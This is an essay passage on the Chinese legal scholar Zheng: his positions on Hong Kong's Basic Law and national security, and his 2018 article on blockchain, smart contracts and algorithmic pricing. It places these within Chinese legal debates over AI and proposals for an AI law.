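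He wants Hong Kong to hold down house prices, tax the very rich more and build a welfare state, a concern carried over from his 2012 *China Reform* essay on a welfare constitution. He writes that the legal systems of Hong Kong and the mainland have much to learn from each other and should converge on a combination of formal and substantive justice.

Zheng's political proposals, however, tend to work against redistribution. He would strengthen the functional constituencies, the legislative seats that business and professional groups fill, because he thinks people in different occupations depend on one another and so have less reason for conflict. But these seats give extra weight to some of the groups with the most to lose from redistribution. He also acknowledges that Beijing has governed Hong Kong largely through an alliance with the city's capitalists.

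In an essay published in a Hong Kong journal, Zheng agrees with Beijing on elections, interpretation and national security but bluntly criticizes mainland scholarship. He writes that no research on sensitive subjects departs from the government's position, and he compares this to a football team that passes the ball only in its own half. After the 2014 protests, he says, everything published on the mainland about Hong Kong took the same line. He contrasts this with the British, who paid for serious research on their colonies because they knew how little they understood them.

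### The case against him

Hong Kong's democrats and many of its lawyers treat the Basic Law as a promise. *The Question of 2047* (2020) recounts how China declared twelve basic policies on Hong Kong in its 1984 treaty with Britain and then turned them into the Basic Law. The Basic Law lists many rights and makes universal suffrage the eventual aim for choosing both the chief executive and the legislature. People who thought that the second system was political and legal had therefore read the text correctly. Hong Kong's economic weight may have helped it get these terms, but the later decline in that weight did not cancel them.

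People outside the opposition also held this view. A June 1997 essay in *Twenty-First Century* interpreted "one country, two systems" as China's formal recognition of the basic value of Hong Kong's institutions and ideas, and expressed the hope that the city would become a model for the rest of the country.

The critics' best legal argument comes from Article 158. The Basic Law forbids any amendment that contradicts China's established basic policies on Hong Kong. If Fu is right that an interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment, the Standing Committee can get around that limit by interpreting the law instead. Zheng comes close to conceding this when he warns that the National People's Congress can change the scope of Hong Kong's autonomy by interpreting or amending the Basic Law.

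The barrister Lo Pui-yin, whom Zheng criticises for writing that Hong Kong's judges had given the city a "second founding", has since argued in *Constitutional Additives in China's Hong Kong* that China's decisions about Hong Kong can raise issues of legitimacy, even though Lo accepts that China is a centralised state. This argument has an obvious application to the patriot test. If no court can review officials' judgements about who is a patriot, they can call any effective opponent unpatriotic. And if Zheng is right about mainland research, those officials would be judging loyalty in Hong Kong while their own scholars told them only what they wanted to hear about the city.

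The Standing Committee passed a national security law for Hong Kong in 2020. The National People's Congress followed with a decision on Hong Kong in 2021, as Jiang Shigong (2022) notes in *A New Chapter for "One Country, Two Systems"*, and that decision led to official vetting of every candidate for the legislature. The Civic Party voted to dissolve itself in 2023, and in 2024 Hong Kong passed the local security legislation that Zheng had called for.

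## The turn to big data, algorithms and AI

Zheng took up digital technology while he was still writing about Hong Kong. His essay on "one country, two systems" appeared in June 2017. He had already consulted an online book about blockchain on 30 April that year, according to a footnote in "Blockchain and the Future Rule of Law" (区块链与未来法治), which he published in 2018 in the Shanghai journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学). He probably turned to digital technology after moving to Shanghai, since the Shanghai directory's list of his work up to 2014 does not include the subject.

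He probably published three other articles on technology in these years. Two were in *Exploration and Free Views* (探索与争鸣): one in 2016 on how law should respond to big data, and "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Law" in 2017. The third, "The Law of Algorithms and the Algorithms of Law", appeared in *China Law Review* in 2018. If the 2016 date is right, the turn came no later than that year. The last title seems to play on both rules that govern algorithms and algorithms that function as rules. The blockchain article is much better evidence of what Zheng thought than these titles are.

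### Doing without the middleman

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep at once, so no single owner can alter it. Its first use was the digital currency bitcoin, but it can also hold property titles, identity documents or contracts. Zheng distinguishes the currency from the technology, as the Chinese government did. In December 2013 the central bank and four other bodies declared that bitcoin was not a real currency. Three years later the government promoted blockchain in its national plan for information technology.

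Zheng's article starts with trust. Villagers can lend to relatives and neighbours, but strangers need courts, banks and regulators. He takes an example from Weber, the medieval partnership in which an investor paid for a merchant's voyage and shared the profit. The investor could not watch the merchant at sea, but he did not have to trust him as long as he trusted the court to enforce their agreement. Zheng calls the rule of law a mechanism of trust that works through such intermediaries.

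Zheng complains that intermediaries gather power and then use it for themselves. An industry may "capture" its regulator, which then serves the industry instead of the public. An office may invent checks and approvals that increase its own power and comfort, including time to read newspapers, chat or even play mahjong at work. Cautious institutions also demand so much proof of ownership that poor people cannot borrow. Zheng cites the economist Hernando de Soto's estimate that five billion people are outside the formal system of credit and capital.

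Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of bitcoin, proposed a way to make payments without intermediaries in November 2008, less than a month after the US government approved a 700-billion-dollar rescue of the banks. A payer signs a transaction with a private key, which is a secret number, and announces it to the network. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. (Zheng compares the private key to the recipient's signature, but the payer signs.) Computers on the network gather new transactions into a block and race to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. The first computer to solve it sends its block to the others. They check that the payments are valid and that nobody has spent the same coin twice, and they accept the block by building the next one on top of it.

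Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who wants to change an old entry must solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, while the rest of the network keeps adding new ones. Whoever solves a puzzle first earns new coins, which is why people call the work "mining".

This protects an entry against later changes even if the entry is false. If a corrupt clerk registers a farmer's land in his own cousin's name, the blockchain will preserve that entry. Zheng hopes that the technology will repair China's property records, which are scattered among government departments and courts and often out of date. He does not address false entries, and a land register would still need an honest official to enter the records.

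### A hotel price and a farmer's loan

Zheng contrasts blockchain with AI, which he describes as a technology for finding patterns in human behaviour, predicting what people will do and influencing their choices. His examples are commercial, including 大数据杀熟 (roughly "fleecing regular customers with big data"), which he says is common on booking platforms.

Suppose a woman books the same hotel every month and has never looked at a rival site. The booking platform has records of her past searches and payments, and those of millions of other customers. A model trained on these records predicts that she will accept a higher price, so the platform offers her the room for 550 yuan and offers the same room for 500 to a new customer it wants to win. The woman pays the 550, and her payment becomes further evidence that the prediction was right.

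This is an algorithmic decision, one that a computer procedure makes or shapes. Nobody at the company has to single her out, and she can discover the difference only by seeing another customer's screen. Because she agreed to the price she saw, an ordinary contract claim is difficult. Zheng's article has no specific remedy for this practice. China's legislature provided one in 2021 with the Personal Information Protection Law, which prohibited unreasonable price differences resulting from automated decisions.

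In Zheng's account, a blockchain records the time and makes result R happen when conditions A, B and C hold, without studying anyone, so he compares it to a law enforcer. A "smart contract" is an agreement written as a program of this kind. His simplest example, a vending machine, comes from Nick Szabo, who wrote about smart contracts in 1997. The machine takes the coin and hands over the goods and the change with no third party involved. Copyright holders had already turned some legal rules into code, using software that limits the number of copies, blocks changes to a work and collects the fee.

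The farmer who borrowed 100 coins until the harvest could sign such a contract. He deposits a digital token that represents the title to his land. Condition A is that the repayment date has passed, B that the 100 coins have not arrived, and C that the token is still in the deposit. When all three hold, the program transfers the land to the lender without a lawyer or a judge. But nobody hears the farmer say that the harvest failed or that the lender deceived him. The program checks only the three conditions, so it cannot apply the general rules against fraud that a court could have used.

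Zheng warns that technical solutions may increase efficiency and certainty while threatening equality and justice, and he wants to avoid a "social physics" that manages human relations by mathematics alone. His warning resembles Weber's account of what people lose under formally rational law, and the smart contract comes close to the machine-like law that Weber said capitalists wanted. This comparison is an inference, because Zheng cites Weber here only on bookkeeping and the medieval partnership. Yu Chengfeng does make the connection in *A New Paradigm for Legal AI* (2024), which uses the traditions of formal and substantive rationality to rethink AI in law.

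Zheng's most hopeful proposal is about property in data. Everyone who goes online produces data, but the platforms keep the profits, so he thinks the "sharing economy" is really an economy of accumulation. He suggests that a blockchain could record each person's contribution and pay for it. But his own description of bitcoin mining gives good reason to doubt this. Rich investors bought large numbers of machines and hired people to run them, and hackers stole other people's computing power. A system that rewards contributions will favour whoever can afford to contribute most, unless the law prevents it.

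### How states tame a technology

Zheng treats money as a constitutional matter. His article quotes Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty, who held that the power to coin money was of the same nature as the power to make law. A currency that crosses borders without passing through a bank makes it harder for the state to collect taxes and manage the economy.

Zheng attributes bitcoin to a libertarian distrust of the state, with Hayek as its main representative. In 1977 Hayek wrote that private competition would produce better money than governments did. Zheng, who had written on Hayek before, calls this view a restatement of the ideas of Robert Welch, founder of the John Birch Society, an American far-right group. The comparison is unfair because Hayek had a theory of how currencies would compete, while Zheng's summary of Welch contains only a complaint about government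 money and inflation.

He takes a better argument from the sociologist Nigel Dodd. Bitcoin has value only because a community believes in it and persuades others to accept it, even though its supporters promise money that needs no trust or social ties. Zheng adds that bitcoin can replace intermediaries only if people use it on a large scale. Long before that point, it would disturb the financial system enough for governments to restrict or ban it.

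An obvious place for governments to intervene was the exchange of bitcoin for ordinary money, which most owners needed sooner or later because few shops accepted bitcoin. American federal regulators, the state of New York and Japan all required businesses that handled the exchange to register or obtain a licence. Bitcoin users are also pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Every payment to or from an address stays on the public record, and an investigator can often work out who is behind the address. Earlier in the same article, Zheng wrongly says that blockchain gives privacy the greatest possible protection because it is anonymous, which contradicts this later passage.

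He also expected official digital currencies to have a strong advantage over private ones, because the official ones carry no legal risk. China began public trials of a digital yuan in 2020. In 2021 it declared cryptocurrency business illegal, which decided the outcome on the mainland before competition could.

Zheng predicts that blockchain, like the internet, will become a new tool for governments to control society and markets. In 2000, US President Bill Clinton compared controlling the internet to nailing jelly to a wall. By 2018, Zheng writes, people recognised that a state could regulate the internet and also use it to monitor the whole of society, as in Orwell's *1984*. He doesn't name a country. He puts much of the blame on users, who prefer a convenient screen to the work of understanding their own machines, and he remarks that with "smart" devices the machine grows clever while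 the person grows stupid.

This was bold for a mainland law journal, but his proposed response is weaker than his analysis of the problem. He says that whether blockchain serves freedom or control depends on how the state steers it through law and policy, which leaves the choice to the same state whose power he has just described. He does not propose, for example, requiring officials to get a court's permission before they trace someone's payments.

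His practical proposals are about efficiency. He argues that blockchain should replace needless checks and approvals, and that courts could use it to store and verify evidence. The Supreme People's Court took up the second idea within months, in September 2018, when it allowed China's specialised internet courts to accept evidence stored on a blockchain if a party could prove its authenticity.

Zheng ends by broadly agreeing with the economist Robert Shiller that human institutions matter more than hardware and software. He quotes Shiller's remark that AI was a long way from fully replacing human intelligence. AI has advanced too much since then for this to be a safe basis for the argument. Zheng's other reason, that laws express choices about the common good, does not depend on what machines can do.

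### Why he took up the subject

In the blockchain article, Zheng explains that he joined the debate because people were increasingly using the technology outside cryptocurrency, including in law. He expected it to change both the social relations that law regulates and how law itself works.

He also links it to his public-law writing. Officials must keep public accounts separate from their own, and Zheng traces the idea of accountability in public law back to the ledger. Here he cites his 2012 article on citizenship, which used the principle of public trust, that those in power hold public resources on behalf of the people. That interest would naturally lead him to notice a ledger that officials cannot falsify.

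Zheng turned to these subjects while the Chinese government was promoting AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for developing it. That October the president of Shanghai's High Court described the city's courts as moving on from big data and "Internet+" to "AI+", in Cui (2017), *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. The courts had plenty of material for training AI systems. Wu Xuyang, whose *Reflections on Law and Artificial Intelligence in Legal Philosophy* (2018) appeared in the same journal issue as Zheng's article, counted nearly thirty million judgments on the national website by June 2017. Zheng's interest predated the plan, since he was reading about blockchain in April, but the plan gave law journals a reason to publish such articles.

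In *Hot and Cold* (2019), Zuo Weimin found that Chinese officials and scholars paid more attention to AI in law than their counterparts in many countries, but that AI had done rather poorly in actual court work. He blamed this partly on insufficient legal data and the limits of the technology.

Zheng's colleague Ji Weidong was working on the same questions. His university profile lists him as head of the university's centre for AI governance and law. His article *Legal Argument in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was supported by a major national grant for research on big data and the courts. Ji thinks that AI can help judges treat like cases alike, but that it may also reduce legal argument to a formality and encourage algorithmic discrimination. His worries resemble Zheng's, but there is no direct evidence that he drew Zheng into the field. Zheng's funding note lists only his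 Eastern Scholar grant. That scheme favours high-technology fields, which may have encouraged him to enter this one.

Zheng's conclusions were much less dramatic than some others from this period. In *The "Death" of Law* (2018), Yu Chengfeng argued that law is useful because it does not learn. When a borrower defaults, the law enforces the debt instead of lowering the expectation that people will repay, whereas a machine-learning system revises its prediction. Yu feared that law would lose its special function if such systems took over. Zheng concludes that technology can change how law operates and make it cheaper, but cannot replace it completely.

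### False problems

Liu Yanhong (2019) soon attacked the boom in *A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research*, complaining that jurists had turned into AI experts overnight and were producing an academic bubble. Liu is a professor of law at Southeast University, where Zheng had lectured on AI the year before. She worked in the field herself, with a national grant that had the same title as Ji's.

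Part of her complaint is that jurists call things AI that are not. Some wrote about a 2015 "robot killing" at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, but the machine was following an automatic routine and had no judgement. Others discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China had used cash machines since 1987.

Liu also objects to questions based on publicity or fantasy. After Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia in 2017, jurists began to ask whether dismantling it would be murder. Liu considers the grant of citizenship a marketing trick from which lawyers can learn nothing. She rejects proposals to punish robots because deleting a program is a repair, not a punishment. A robot feels no pain, she argues, and is in this respect inferior even to an ant. She adds that if machines did become cleverer than people, they would hardly accept the laws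 that today's jurists had written for them.

Liu uses these examples to defend doctrinal scholarship. She thinks that jurists were writing policy advice when they should have been working out how existing rules applied. In her view, AI had only created new situations in which to apply existing legal knowledge, without challenging the basic theory or doctrine of law.

Liu's article does not name Zheng in its text or notes, and most of it does not fit his work on blockchain. Zheng writes about a technology already in use and regulations already in force. He also repeats Szabo's statement that smart contracts do not involve AI, so his vending machine example does not show the confusion Liu found in the articles on cash machines. Her point about doctrine fits him better, because he cites regulations from several countries but does not work through any Chinese dispute over a smart contract or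 show how a Chinese court should decide one.

Zheng has no known reply to Liu, but the article suggests a good one. If the farmer's land changes hands automatically, the legal question includes whether the farmer ever reaches a judge, as well as which rule the judge should apply. Doctrinal scholars can say whether the transfer was valid, but they also need to know what happens when a program acts before any court can.

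Later events weakened Liu's case as well. She dismissed copyright in AI output as a false problem, but in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court had to decide such a dispute, and it protected an AI-generated image because the human user had made creative choices. She also treated AI that acts on its own as a matter for a remote future, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Her objection to punishing machines is still strong. Sun Jianwei notes in *How Academic Law Journals Respond to Digital Law* (2026) that the field still often faces the charge of anti-intellectualism, the label Liu chose.

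### From blockchain to an AI law

Zheng's main later publication on technology is the book *The Legal Configuration of the Digital Society*. FoodTalks says Shanghai People's Publishing House published it and lists it as one of his two representative books, along with the 2022 book named after his 1998 article. "Digital society" is a much broader subject than blockchain, but it is unclear from the title whether he had changed his mind about the state's role in it.

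His views on generative AI, AI agents and catastrophic risk are unconfirmed, though he may well have published on all three, given how much he writes. In 2018 the dangers he associated with AI were manipulation and exploitation by companies, and he did not discuss whether people might lose control of it.

The same uncertainty applies to whether China should have a general AI law, which became a leading question for Chinese jurists. By 2024 groups of scholars had published complete drafts of one, and a journal of Beihang University in Beijing invited eight specialists, not including Zheng, to debate the question in *An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (2024). The editors wrote that support for legislation had become the mainstream view, though the law's aims, structure and rules were still in dispute.

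*AI Legislation in China: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit* (2026) reports that by June 2026 China had committed itself to drafting AI legislation. The essay appeared in *Twenty-First Century*, the journal in which Zheng had published on Hong Kong. It opposes early, strict and uniform regulation, arguing that AI systems differ too much in ability and use for one list of risks to cover them all.
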